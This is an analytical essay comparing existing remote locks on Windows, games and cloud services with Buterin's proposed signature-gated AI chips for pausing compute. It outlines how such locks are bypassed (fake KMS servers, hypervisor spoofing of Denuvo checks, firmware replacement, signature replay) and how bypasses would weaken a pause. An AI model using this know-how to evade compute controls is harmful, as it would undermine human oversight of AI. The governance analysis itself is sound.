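# Remote disabling of commercial equipment in practice, and what it shows about AI chips that need signatures to run

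## The proposal for AI chips that need a weekly signature, and how remote locks work

A remote lock is any mechanism that lets someone other than a device's user stop the device from a distance. Companies already sell software, computer games, tractors, satellite terminals, phones, cars, trains and computing hardware with such locks in or around them. Whoever can close or open a lock is its controller. The controller may be a manufacturer, dealer, lender, network operator or state. Controllers mostly use these locks against theft, unpaid loans and unlicensed copying, and sometimes for purposes they do not advertise.

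Some people want to put a similar lock on the chips that run artificial intelligence. The largest AI models need huge numbers of specialised chips, most of them in data centres, so whoever controlled the lock could quickly slow AI down everywhere at once. Nobody has run such a lock at world scale, so the closest evidence of how one might work or fail comes from older locks on other equipment. At least one proposal for AI chips is specific enough to compare with them.

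### Buterin's soft pause

The proposal comes from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum. His essay *d/acc* (Buterin, January 2025) replies to critics of his general programme, which is to speed up technologies that protect people without handing more power to central authorities. People worried about AI safety had told him that this might work given half a century, but that if human-level AI was three years away and superintelligence three years after that, someone also had to slow down the dangerous technologies. Buterin found this the most compelling argument against his position and set out what regulation he would support if the critics turned out to be right.

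His first choice is liability, so that people who cause damage with AI can be sued. He would make users liable first, then the companies that build and deploy the models, and perhaps also the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks on the way to a catastrophe. He would want the chip lock only if he became convinced that liability rules were too weak.

Under the proposal, industrial-scale AI hardware, but not consumer hardware, would carry a trusted chip that lets it keep running only if it gets all three required signatures from major international bodies each week. At least one of those bodies must have no military affiliation. The signatures would be the same for every device, so there would be no practical way to authorise one machine without authorising all the others. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by about 90 to 99% for one to two years at a critical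 moment. Buterin thinks even a pause this short would be valuable, because a year in "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

He does not name the bodies or set a grace period, which is the time a device keeps running after it misses a renewal. Building the trusted chip is a separate engineering problem, and others have drawn up designs for it.

Buterin favors the proposal in large part because it treats everyone equally. He thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI disaster, and that any safety rule a government passes will by default exempt its own military. A signature that works for every chip or for none leaves little room for such exemptions. He contrasts this with export controls, which rest on trusting one's own side and not the other. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) raises a related objection to a plan in which the AI companies most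 concerned with safety would race ahead of the rest and pause among themselves at the last moment.

He also gives more practical reasons. Inspectors could verify the lock by random checks. Going online every week for a signature is annoying enough that people would resist extending the scheme to laptops. And a rule about hardware should stay useful longer than one based on training cost. California's failed bill SB-1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million.

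His most important claim for a comparison with existing locks is that, until the critical moment comes, merely having the ability to pause "would cause little harm to developers." That holds only if the lock rarely closes by mistake and nobody closes it for the wrong reasons. Both conditions apply to any remote lock, and banks, carmakers and phone networks have been learning for years how often they are met.

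Buterin says the scheme has holes and is a stopgap, since what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years, but he still supports its aim. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed a national moratorium on building data centres, probably the first member of Congress to do so (Davidson, 2025, *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*). Buterin replied on X that it would be better to build a "pause button" that could cut computing power by 90 to 99% if the risks became more acute (Basu, *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*).

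Others have since taken up similar ideas. Hsiao (2026) reported in *AI researchers urge international safeguards* that more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies called in July 2026 for an international framework that could deliberately slow frontier AI. The following month, in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, Perrigo (2026) described a small group of engineers working on the technology for it. Krueger (2026) argued in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* that stopping AI is possible but that a pause has to target the chips.

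### Signatures, and the trouble with old ones

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that any device with the matching public key can check. The controller generates the two keys as a pair, keeps the secret one safe and has the manufacturer build the public one into every device. To issue a permission, the controller computes a signature from the message and the secret key. The device then uses the public key to check the signature against the message. The check succeeds only if the signature was made with the secret key and nobody has altered the message since.

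The public key cannot make signatures, so an owner who takes a chip apart and reads the key still cannot sign anything. The signature does not need a secure network connection, or any connection. It is a small piece of data that a technician could carry into a data centre on a memory stick.

Under Buterin's rule, each of the three bodies would hold its own secret key, and the chip would check for all three signatures. Forgery would be hard because a thief would need keys from all three organisations, but any one body could halt every chip by not signing, deliberately or by accident. Suppose each body misses its deadline, through a technical or bureaucratic fault, in one week out of a thousand, independently of the others. The chips need 156 signatures a year, so the chance that at least one comes late is 1 − 0.999^156, or about 14%. Without a grace period, one late signature would stop the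 chips worldwide. Requiring only two of the three signatures would make such accidents far rarer, but a thief would then need only two keys, and no single body could call a pause.

A signature does not expire by itself, so if the signed message said only "keep running", an owner could record it once and replay it to the chip every week. Designers usually prevent this by having the device generate a new random number each time for the controller to sign, so that old signatures no longer work. Buterin's scheme rules this method out, because a signature on one chip's random number would authorise only that chip, and he wants signatures that cannot be used to single out a device.

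The remaining options are to put a date or a serial number in the signed message. A date works only if the owner cannot set back the chip's clock. A serial number needs a memory that the owner cannot reset. With serial numbers, a chip that was switched off for ten weeks would also have ten unused permissions, which could keep it running for the first ten weeks of a pause unless they also expire by date. Protection against replay therefore depends less on the mathematics than on securing a clock or a memory in hardware that the owner has in their possession.

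Buterin mentions the option of also requiring proof that the bodies published the signatures on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can rewrite. He does not explain why, but the likely reason is to stop the three bodies from announcing a pause and then secretly giving signatures to one favoured army. If chips accept only published signatures, any signature that keeps the army's chips running will keep everyone else's running too.

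Recent warnings have cast some doubt on the mathematics behind digital signatures. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use, though with no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA did not specify which systems (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and told people to assume that the warning concerned anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two families of methods behind most digital signatures today (post quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*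 (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they too advised businesses to move quickly to newer algorithms.

A chip with the signature check fixed in its silicon cannot switch algorithms through a software update, as a website can, and AI chips stay in service for years. If someone learned to forge the signatures, anyone with their method could immediately unlock every chip that relied on the broken algorithm.

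### Three kinds of lock, and what each does in silence

Remote locks differ most in what the device does when it loses contact with its controller. Engineers say a device "fails open" if it keeps running and "fails closed" if it stops.

A device with a stop command runs until it receives an order to stop. It fails open, meaning that it keeps running if it loses contact. Honest users therefore notice nothing when they drive through a tunnel or the server breaks down, but a dishonest user who expects the order can try to block it.

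With a renewable permission, by contrast, the device stops after any grace period unless it regularly receives fresh permission to run, so the owner gains nothing by cutting the connection. To keep it running, the owner has to forge a permission, reuse an old one or tamper with the part that does the checking. The drawback is that if the controller's server breaks down or the company goes bankrupt, every device it serves will stop when the grace period ends unless renewals resume. A long grace period leaves time for repairs, but it gives the same time to someone whom the controller has refused on purpose. With weekly renewal and four weeks of grace, a pause would take up to five weeks to take effect.

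In network refusal, the lock is outside the device. The network or server that the device depends on refuses to serve it, usually after checking either an allowlist of the only devices that may work or a blocklist of devices that may not. The device can still do anything that doesn't need the network, so a blocked phone still takes photographs. If the device loses contact with the network, it loses the service whether or not there is a lock. It is more informative to look at what happens when the network loses contact with its own list. An operator that cannot reach its blocklist may decide to serve everyone, so the lock fails open, while one that cannot reach its allowlist may serve nobody. Users can get round network refusal by finding another network that will accept the device, or by giving the device a false identity.

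Many products combine these methods. A game may check a licence when it starts and also depend on the publisher's server for many of its features.

Buterin's lock is a renewable permission that fails closed. The chips run only while three bodies keep signing, and they stop if any one of them stops, much as a train stops when the driver releases a pedal that must be held down. The phrase "pause button" is a little misleading, because nobody has to press anything to start the pause. An owner who disconnects the chips only makes them stop sooner. But a lost connection or an unresponsive controller, which would pass unnoticed with a stop command, would shut down data centres.

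### Circumvention, abuse and accidental failure

A lock can go wrong by failing to stop a device that its controller wants stopped, or by stopping a device that should run. In the second case, it matters whether someone stopped the device on purpose.

Circumvention means that a device works although its controller has refused it or never authorised it. Abuse means that the controller, an insider such as a dismissed employee, or an outsider who has broken in uses the lock for something other than its stated purpose. Accidental failure means that authorised devices stop although nobody meant them to. Suppose a lender disables the car of a customer who has paid on time. This is an accidental failure if a clerk mixed up two accounts, and abuse if the lender wanted leverage in some other quarrel. The driver can't tell the two apart from the car's behaviour, which is one reason the public record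 often doesn't show which occurred.

People also get around many existing locks by posing as someone the controller would serve, using a false name or a front company. This would achieve little against Buterin's lock during a pause, because no customer anywhere would have permission. The relevant ways around it are tampering with the lock, forging or replaying signatures, and using hardware that never had the lock.

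It is hard to turn any of this into a failure rate, because often neither the number of failures nor the total to divide it by is public. News outlets report the day a lock strands thousands of people but not the years in which it worked, so press stories make locks look worse than they are. Hidden bypasses make locks look better than they are, because people who get round a lock have good reason to hide it, and the controller may not know or may prefer not to say. For example, if a company finds that 2% of its devices run without authorisation, but its checks catch only one bypass in five, the true figure is 10%.

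Even a record with no failures is weaker evidence of reliability than one would hope. If nothing has gone wrong during a period of observation, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, at three divided by the length of that period. Ten years without a worldwide outage are therefore still compatible with a rate of 0.3 outages a year, or about one every three years. An incident reported without the total amount of operation it came from shows that a kind of failure can happen and roughly how large it can get, but not how often to expect it.

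### How much bypassing a pause could stand

For circumvention, at least, the proposal comes with its own target, so it is possible to work out what rate would sink it. Let s be the share of world compute that carries the lock, and let c be the share of that locked compute that runs on regardless during a pause. World compute then falls by

s × (1 − c)

The compute that still runs is the unlocked part, 1 − s, plus the bypassed part, s × c. If 95% of compute carries the lock and 5% of that is bypassed, the cut is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, which just reaches the lower end of Buterin's range. If 20% of the locked compute is bypassed, the cut is 76%.

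| Share of compute with the lock (s) | Cut if nothing bypasses it | Cut if c = 5% | Cut if c = 10% | Cut if c = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.0% | 94.1% | 89.1% | 79.2% |
| 95% | 95.0% | 90.3% | 85.5% | 76.0% |
| 90% | 90.0% | 85.5% | 81.0% | 72.0% |
| 80% | 80.0% | 76.0% | 72.0% | 64.0% |

The difference between 90% and 76% matters because Buterin's argument depends on the factor by which compute falls. He thinks that cutting it by a factor of 10 to 100 could decide whether a runaway AI wins or loses a fast-moving fight against the humans trying to stop it. A 90% cut reduces compute tenfold, but a 76% cut leaves 24% running, which is only about a fourfold reduction.

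The upper end of the range is far harder to reach. A 99% cut requires s to be at least 0.99 even if no chips bypass the lock. If s is 0.995, c can be at most about 0.5%.

Coverage would also take time to build, because only new hardware would have the lock. As an illustration, if world compute doubled every year, every new chip carried the lock from a certain day on, and the old chips stayed in use, then s, the share of compute with the lock, would pass 90% after about 3.3 years and 99% after about 6.6. Buterin was writing for a world in which the danger might be five years away, which falls between those two points.

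So the figure to look for in the record of other locks is c, the share that escapes the lock. If more than about 5% of a lock's targets escape it, that would be a bad sign for locks on AI chips. For chips, though, c is a share of compute and not of owners, so one large data centre that gets round the lock can count for more than ten thousand hobbyists who do. Also, most existing locks disable a few devices at a time, such as a stolen phone or a car with missed payments, while the rest go on working. A pause would disable every locked chip in the world on the same day, for a year or more, and all their owners would start looking for a way round it at once.

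## Windows activation

Microsoft introduced activation with Windows XP in 2001 to stop people from installing one paid copy on many PCs. It is now one of the most widespread remote locks, and the version for large organisations renews every seven days, as Buterin's chips would. The penalty for failing the check is very light, which affects both how people treat the lock and how much harm accidental failures do.

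### One activation, or one every week

On a home PC, activation normally happens once. Windows sends Microsoft a product key and a code calculated from the PC's hardware. If the licence is valid and not in use elsewhere, Microsoft's server confirms it and keeps a record linking it to that hardware. The PC can then stay offline for years. An owner who replaces a major part, such as the motherboard, may have to activate again because the code no longer matches.

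For years, people whose PCs had no internet connection could activate Windows by phone, reading out one long number and typing in another. Microsoft has ended phone activation and now sends them to a web portal, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Kills Offline Phone-Based Windows Activation, Moves Fully Online Now*.

An organisation with many PCs can instead run its own licensing server, using Microsoft's Key Management Service (KMS). Microsoft activates the server, the server activates the PCs, and the PCs never have to contact Microsoft about their licences. A KMS server activates PCs only once at least 25 of them have contacted it, presumably to discourage people from setting one up at home. Some graphics processors in data centres also depend on licence servers.

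KMS activation is a renewable permission. It lasts 180 days, but the PC tries to renew it every seven days, and each success restarts the 180 days. If they run out, Microsoft allows a 30-day grace period before the PC goes into "notification mode". Microsoft's *KMS Activation Timing and Discovery for Volume Activation* gives the same timetable without the grace period, so recent versions of Windows may not have one. A status report in NC State University's *Windows Activation* shows a machine with 259,097 of its 259,200 minutes (180 days) left, so it had renewed 103 minutes earlier.

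| | Windows under KMS | Buterin's AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal | Every 7 days | Every 7 days |
| How long one permission lasts | 180 days | 7 days |
| Grace period after that | Up to 30 days | Not specified |
| Who gives permission | A server that the customer runs | Three international bodies |
| What happens without it | Reminders and a few locked settings | The chip stops |

The weekly schedule is the same, but the consequences of missing a week are very different. A PC in regular contact with its licensing server has always renewed within the past seven days, so the server would have to be down for at least 173 days before the first PC lost its activation. That is probably enough time for even a poorly run IT department to repair the server.

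With the same timetable, AI chips would be almost immune to accidents, but a pause would hardly work. If the three bodies stopped signing on 1 January, the chips would not stop until the last ten days of July, more than halfway through a one-year pause.

A much shorter grace period would prevent most of the accidents. With one week of grace, the chips would stop only if signatures were missing two weeks in a row. If each body independently misses one week in a thousand, as in the earlier example, this cuts the chance of a worldwide stop from about 14% a year to about 0.05%. The real improvement would be smaller, because whatever stops a body from signing one week may well stop it the next, but it would still be large for a shutdown delay of only seven days.

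### What a PC can do without activation

Windows 10 and 11 keep working without activation. The owner can still run programs, browse the web and install security updates, but Windows puts a watermark in the corner of the screen, shows reminders, and blocks the settings for changing the wallpaper and colours.

Microsoft tried a harsher penalty in the first release of Windows Vista, in 2007. If owners did not activate in time, their PCs entered a "reduced functionality mode" that allowed little more than browsing the web for an hour at a time. Microsoft dropped this mode about a year later, in Vista's first service pack.

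Microsoft had several reasons to be gentle. Any check makes mistakes, and those mistakes hurt paying customers. A PC without security updates can also spread viruses to other people's PCs, which is probably why Microsoft lets unlicensed copies receive the updates. And people who use Windows without a license aren't learning to use a competitor's product. Bill Gates told an audience at the University of Washington in 1998 that as long as people in China were going to steal software, Microsoft wanted them to steal its own, and that it would work out how to collect the money later. In *So what happened?*, a post about an accident in 2007, Microsoft described the loss of features after a failed check as a way "to provide notice to the customer".

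Unactivated Windows keeps running with a watermark in the corner of the screen. A pause on AI could not be this lenient, because a chip that kept training models would defeat the purpose.

### Imitation servers and other ways round

For many years, people have activated unlicensed copies of Windows with imitation licensing servers. The PC sends its usual request, a program imitating a company's KMS server approves it, and Windows records the activation as valid. TechSpot's *Microsoft is using TPM chips to crack down on pirated Windows activations* mentions one such service, run by a group called Massgrave, that a PC has to contact only every six months, which matches the 180 days that a real KMS activation lasts.

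In July 2026 Microsoft acknowledged that attackers had "exploited fake or cloned KMS servers" and called the existing scheme "vulnerable to spoofing". The scheme is vulnerable because Microsoft has to give the server software to its customers, and someone can extract and copy whatever that software uses to prove that it is genuine. Buterin's three bodies would not have this problem, since they would never give anyone their secret keys.

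Microsoft's remedy is to require a Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip, in licensing servers under the next long-term release of Windows Server. A server will use the chip to prove to Microsoft that it is running on genuine equipment that nobody has tampered with. The rule covers companies' licensing servers and not individual PCs, as Notebookcheck's *Windows 11* pointed out, though some news outlets took it to mean that pirated copies of Windows 11 would soon stop working.

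Other methods don't need a server. In February 2025 Massgrave released a tool that could activate every edition of every Windows version since Windows 7, and every version of Microsoft Office since 2013, according to Android Authority's *This open-source tool can activate practically every Windows and Office release* (2025). Windows 7 came out in 2009, so one tool covered about fifteen years of products. TechSpot reported at the time that the group also published a detailed explanation of how Microsoft's protection worked and how the group had found the weakness.

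Microsoft does close some of the holes, but slowly. One older method worked without an internet connection and gave a PC a volume licence that ran until 2038 instead of lasting 180 days. It relied on a component that helped to decide whether a copy of Windows was eligible for an upgrade. Microsoft removed the component from its installation media in January 2024, but the method kept working in some form until the November 2025 security update disabled it, according to Neowin's *Microsoft axes popular free Windows 11/10 KMS activation hack* (2025). Massgrave dropped the method from its next version. In July 2026 TechSpot still expected the ordinary imitation servers to work, and the method from February 2025 was also available.

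The deeper weakness is that the check runs on a computer the user controls. However good the cryptography is, a program on the PC eventually has to compare two values and store whether the licence is valid. A user with full rights over the PC can change that stored result, the program or the clock without forging anything. Microsoft can hide or move the check, as game publishers work hard to do, but everything needed to find it is on the user's disk.

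Bypassing activation also takes only one skilled person. Once that person has turned the method into a program, anyone can download it for free and run it without technical skill.

Whether a bypass can be copied probably matters more than how hard it is to find. A check built into an AI chip's circuits would be harder to alter than the one in Windows, because the owner cannot change circuits by downloading software. If bypassing it meant physically tampering with each chip, the owner of a data centre with 100,000 chips would have to do so 100,000 times. But if the check were in firmware, the software stored inside the chip, and the owner could replace that firmware, a bypass could be copied from chip to chip, much as it can between Windows computers.

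### Estimates of unlicensed software

Public sources give no count of the PCs that people have activated in these ways. The nearest figures come from BSA, a trade group of software companies that includes Microsoft. Its last *Global Software Survey* (2018) estimated that 37% of the software on the world's PCs was unlicensed in 2017. The share was 15% in the United States and 66% in China.

To produce the estimate, the research firm IDC surveyed PC users and IT managers about the software on their machines and scaled the answers up to all the PCs in each country. It then divided the industry's revenue by an average price to work out how many programs people had paid for, and counted the rest as unlicensed.

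Subtracting one rough number from another magnifies the errors in both. Suppose IDC estimated 100 installed programs, of which 63 were paid for. If the true number of installed programs was 90, the unlicensed share would be 30% instead of 37%. BSA's members also wanted governments to enforce copyright more strictly, so a high figure suited them. The survey covered all kinds of PC software, including programs with no lock. It also included companies that had installed a program on more PCs than they had paid for.

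The survey's 37% measures unlicensed use rather than broken locks, so it can't be used to estimate how much compute would escape a lock on AI chips. If 95% of the world's compute carried the lock and 37% of that escaped it, a pause would cut computing power by only 60%, or a factor of 2.5, while Buterin wants a factor of at least 10.

Windows activation works the same way in China as in the United States, so most of the gap between the two countries must come from incomes, law enforcement and habit. The lock therefore seems to work well mainly where people would have paid anyway or fear getting caught. Large data centres resemble the American companies in the survey because they have known owners with a lot to lose. But if a government decided to shield its own data centres from a pause, the fear of the law would disappear, and the lock would have to enforce the pause without it.

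### Genuine copies that failed the check

In 2007 Microsoft ran a second check, called validation, on copies of Windows that had already been activated. At about 3:30 p.m. Pacific time on Friday 24 August, its servers began to reject genuine copies. The fault lasted until about 11:15 the next morning, almost 20 hours, and affected fewer than 12,000 PCs worldwide, according to Microsoft's *Update on validation issues*.

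Someone mistakenly sent unfinished code to the live servers, which had not yet received a recent change to strengthen the encryption of product keys, and the servers rejected valid requests. Staff rolled back the code in less than half an hour, which fixed activation, and they assumed that it had fixed validation too. Validation was still failing, but they lacked the monitoring to notice and only found out that evening from forum posts and calls to customer support.

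Microsoft had designed validation to fail open, so that every PC would pass if the servers were down. That did not help here because the servers were running but returned wrong results, which is also why Microsoft insisted that this had not been an outage. One reader replied that Microsoft could have disconnected the servers during the repair so that every customer would pass.

The PCs kept running, and none went into reduced functionality mode. They lost Vista's transparent window effects, optional updates and a feature that speeded up the PC. Their built-in security program removed only severe threats. The message that the copy was "not genuine" may have done more damage. A software developer in Germany wrote under Microsoft's post that he had accused his son and his daughter's friend of stealing his licence key. They were still angry with him days later. Cherry (2007), in *Windows Genuine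 Advantage Outage*, criticised Microsoft for refusing to call the failure an outage.

The accident is relevant to AI chips because a change in encryption caused it. If AI chips had to move to a new signature algorithm, one of the three bodies might start signing with it before all the chips could verify the new signatures. A signature that a chip can't verify has the same effect as a missing one, so every chip without the update would stop when its last valid permission ran out, even though all three bodies had signed on time and wanted the chips to run.

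Another fault, in November 2018, hit copies of Windows 10 Pro. Owners in the United States, Japan, Korea and elsewhere found their PCs deactivated, although many had changed nothing. Windows Central's *Windows 10 activation server issue causes PCs to lose activated status* (2018) traced the problem to Microsoft's activation servers. Microsoft said the same day that its engineers had dealt with it and that PCs would recover automatically within 24 hours. The company said the problem affected "a limited number of customers" but gave neither a count nor a detailed cause, according to Tom's Hardware's *A Bug Appears to Deactivate Windows 10 Pro* (2018). The lock had technically closed, since Windows treated these PCs as unlicensed, but owners could keep using them with a watermark on the screen.

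Faults can also start on the device. In November 2026 Microsoft's monthly security updates broke the commands that many companies use to activate PCs and servers automatically, and it had to issue emergency repairs that Friday. Microsoft said machines that were already active and had the right key should not be affected, according to Pixel Magazine's *Microsoft lança atualizações de emergência para falhas de ativação no Windows* (2026). Because each permission lasts 180 days, a company has months to install the repair before the permissions on its active machines expire.

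These faults can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the number of PCs affected is known only for the 2007 fault, and Microsoft did not say how many validations its servers handled in those 20 hours. The three faults show that even a large and experienced software company sometimes rejects customers by mistake. Any of these faults could have been a disaster if it had affected AI chips that stop immediately.

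### The suspension of Nayara Energy

In July 2025 Microsoft deliberately cut off a paying customer by suspending its cloud services, not through Windows activation. The customer was Nayara Energy, an Indian company that runs the country's third-biggest refinery and about 6,600 filling stations, and is 49% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July, and Microsoft then suspended its services. Employees lost access to their official email and the company data they needed for daily work, and Nayara turned to an Indian provider, Rediff, so that they could communicate, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025).

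Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, complaining that Microsoft was keeping it from "its own data, proprietary tools, and products" despite fully paid licences (The Week, *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*, 2025). That wording could include Windows, but press reports list only email and cloud access among the affected services, and none describes PCs losing their activation. This was a network refusal, in which Microsoft's servers stopped serving Nayara while the company's own machines kept running.

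The court issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July. By the next hearing, on 30 July, Microsoft had restored the services, so the suspension lasted twelve days at most. Thyagarajan (2025) reported in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* that Nayara withdrew its petition and that the judge left it free to return to court if the trouble started again. Nayara said the court had disposed of the petition in its favour (WorldECR, 2025), but the court never ruled on whether the suspension was lawful. Microsoft said it was still discussing with the EU how to keep the services going.

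Whether this was abuse depends on whose law applies. Microsoft reportedly acted to comply with EU sanctions, not for reasons of its own. But Nayara is an Indian company, and it argued that the suspension had no basis in Indian law or in its contract. It found that a foreign government could get Microsoft to cut off the email and data storage it had bought.

Windows activation would have been a poor way to disable Nayara's PCs. If they renewed their activation through a licensing server in Nayara's own offices, they would have stayed active for about six months whatever Microsoft did, and then shown a watermark. Microsoft's cloud services gave it far more power to disrupt Nayara, although they were not sold as a means of remote disabling.

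Buterin's signatures could not have singled out Nayara, because they work for every chip or for none. A government using them against one company would have to stop its own country's chips as well, which should deter most governments. A government whose country has few AI chips would have much less to lose, and it would need influence over only one of the three bodies.

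## Online checks in computer games

A PC that fails Windows activation still runs programs, but a computer game that fails its online check usually won't start. Games are therefore a better guide to how a strict lock holds up on equipment the user owns. Skilled people attack these locks from the day a game goes on sale and announce when they succeed, so outsiders can see how long many of the locks lasted.

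### One check, repeated checks, or a game that runs partly elsewhere

The best-known lock for PC games is Denuvo Anti-Tamper, which publishers have used since 2014. They buy it from Denuvo, an Austrian company owned by the security firm Irdeto. It usually needs only one online check, when a player first starts the game. Denuvo's server receives details of the PC and sends back a token that works only on that PC. The token lasts until the hardware or software changes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked in all single-player games it previously protected*, so many players can stay offline for months.

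Even this mild check sometimes rejects paying customers. Players who ran *Pragmata* on Linux hit a limit of five machines because the check counted each new version of Proton, which runs Windows games on Linux, as another machine. Notebookcheck's *Denuvo bolsters DRM in Steam games, even as hypervisor achieves piracy milestone* explains that exceeding such a limit can lock a player out for 24 hours.

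A stricter design gives the token an expiry date, making it a renewable permission like the Windows activation that large organisations use. A player who stays offline past that date can't start the game until the PC reconnects.

Other publishers keep part of the game on their own servers. In the PC version of *Diablo III*, for example, Blizzard's servers control the monsters and determine what treasure they drop. The player's PC mostly draws the scene and sends the player's commands to the servers.

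Keeping part of the game on a server protects best against copying. With a token of either kind, the buyer has the complete game on disk, and a cracker can disable the check or fake the response it expects. When the server runs part of the game, the buyer never receives that part. A cracker has to write a substitute server, working out what the original did from the messages it exchanged with players. Fans have done this for some games. Nostalrius, an unofficial server for an early version of *World of Warcraft*, had about 150,000 active players by its operators' count when it closed in 2016 under legal pressure from Blizzard. But writing a substitute server is slow, and someone has to keep paying to run it.

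The protection also depends on how much of the game runs on the server. When *SimCity* came out in March 2013, its developer said that the servers did a significant part of the game's calculations. Within about ten days, a player had altered the game so that a city kept running without a connection, because the simulation ran on the PC. He could not save the game or use the links between cities.

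An AI chip cannot use this design, because it does all its computing itself. Someone who rents chips in another company's data centre is like a *Diablo III* player, since the provider can stop serving them and they have nothing to crack. But the owner of the data centre has the entire machine, as the buyer of a Denuvo game has the entire game.

### What a few weeks of protection are worth

Publishers pay for the lock, even though they know crackers will probably break it eventually, because a game earns most of its money soon after release. William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, tried to measure how much delaying a crack is worth. He studied 86 Denuvo games released on the online store Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to heise online's *Games*.

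Comparing the sales of cracked and uncracked games would be misleading if crackers targeted the most popular titles first. Volckmann therefore looked for anything that predicted how soon a game would be cracked, and found nothing. Expensive or well-reviewed games were not cracked sooner than others, and TechSpot added that genre and gameplay made no difference either. If the timing of a crack is random, the sales of games still uncracked at a given age show roughly how the cracked ones would have sold otherwise.

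A crack in the first week cost a game about 20% of its total revenue, and one after six weeks cost about 5%, according to WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024). After twelve weeks the loss was close to zero. A simple curve fits all three figures. If the loss starts at 20% and halves every three weeks, a crack t weeks after release costs

20% × 2^(−t/3)

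which gives 5% at six weeks and 1.25% at twelve.

These estimates are rough because Volckmann had no sales figures and used the numbers of Steam reviews and players instead, as Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* noted. Failing to find a pattern in 86 games also doesn't prove that there is none, since crackers may prefer some games for reasons that prices and review scores don't reflect.

Still, the general pattern is plausible and fits how many publishers behave. Volckmann concluded that there was little reason to keep Denuvo in a game for more than three months, and TechSpot reported that Ubisoft, Electronic Arts (EA), Square Enix and others often remove it some months after launch. By this standard, a lock can succeed even if anyone who tries can break it a year later.

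Denuvo matters most in the first few weeks after a game's release, when crackers have had the least time to study it. By contrast, a lock used to enforce a pause on AI might first be needed five years after the chip left the factory, and it would then have to hold for another year or two. Twelve weeks of protection would cover less than a quarter of a one-year pause. However, few owners would look for a bypass while the signatures kept arriving, because they would gain nothing from it. The exception would be a government that expected a pause and did not intend to obey it, which would have a strong reason to start early.

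Volckmann's 20% revenue loss also gives a rough idea of how many people use a bypass once it exists. With a free copy available from the first week, the game still earned about four-fifths of what it would have earned otherwise. If the lost revenue measures the buyers who took the free copy, then c, the share that escapes the lock, was about 20%, roughly four times the highest share at which a pause would still work.

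If a bypass were equally easy to use, the share of people using it would probably be higher for chips than for games, because the owner of a paused data centre could not buy permission to run its chips. Players can pay for a game, and many do because the paid version is convenient and free of viruses.

### How Denuvo lost every game on the list

Until late 2025, crackers had to take each game apart separately and patch Denuvo's checks, which usually took months. Then two groups, MKDev and DenuvOwO, found a way to pass the checks without changing them. Their method uses a hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating system and controls what information other programs receive about the hardware. When Denuvo checks the PC, the hypervisor returns the values needed to pass.

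TweakTown's *Hypervisor-based bypasses defeat Denuvo with day-zero cracks* reported in March 2026 that a much faster method let pirates release games, including *Crimson Desert*, on the day they went on sale. An Irdeto executive said the company was already working on updated versions of Denuvo.

To use the bypass, players had to switch off some of Windows' security features and trust pirates with the deepest level of access to their PC. Many preferred conventional cracks, which an anonymous cracker called voices38 supplied. *Resident Evil Requiem* came out on 27 February 2026 with the latest version of Denuvo, and voices38 cracked it about a month and a half later, according to DSOGaming. By Volckmann's estimates, a crack at that point would cost the publisher about 5% of its revenue.

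Tom's Hardware reported that by late April the community's list of single-player Denuvo games that nobody had cracked or bypassed was empty, so 100% of titles had escaped the lock. That doesn't mean every player used a pirated copy, and a bypass that requires weakening Windows is a less complete defeat than a crack. But conventional cracks followed for many of the same games. According to Notebookcheck, voices38 released five within about 24 hours on 5 and 6 September, and someone else cracked *Far Cry 5*. Several of these games had gone about two years or more without a conventional crack. DSOGaming pointed out that *Persona 3 Reload*, for example, came out in February 2024.

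Denuvo had protected some games for years, but within a few months it no longer protected any of them. Although each game had its own copy, the copies shared a weakness, and a method that bypassed one could, with some adjustment, bypass the next. Publishers could infer very little from how long a copy had already lasted about how long it would keep working.

AI chips that shared one lock design would have the same problem. Using several designs would only partly limit the damage. Suppose four manufacturers each made a quarter of the locked chips and used unrelated locks. If 95% of world compute were locked and one design failed completely, the remaining locks could cut world compute by 0.95 × 0.75, or about 71%. Keeping that figure at 90% after losing one design would take about twenty unrelated designs, each on an equal share of the chips. The AI chip industry has nowhere near twenty manufacturers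 of equal size.

### Permissions that last 14 or 30 days

At about the time the list reached zero, Andreh, a developer of the hypervisor bypass, discovered a stricter check in some games from the publisher 2K, including *NBA 2K25*, *NBA 2K26* and *Marvel's Midnight Suns*. As VGC's *As hackers say they've cracked Denuvo DRM* described, the token in these games expires after 14 days, and the game then won't load until the player goes online to get a new one, which lasts another 14 days.

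News outlets disagreed about whether the check would stop pirates. Tom's Hardware thought the bypass could not imitate the check, because the answer has to come from Denuvo's server. Notebookcheck expected the check to have no effect on pirates and to inconvenience only paying players with poor internet connections.

Tom's Hardware was probably right that nobody could forge the server's response, if Denuvo signs it properly. But the code that requests and acts on that response runs on the player's PC, and Tom's Hardware noted that a full crack could remove it. The expiry date makes it harder to get past the lock with a copied token, but it does much less to stop someone who can rewrite the program that checks the date.

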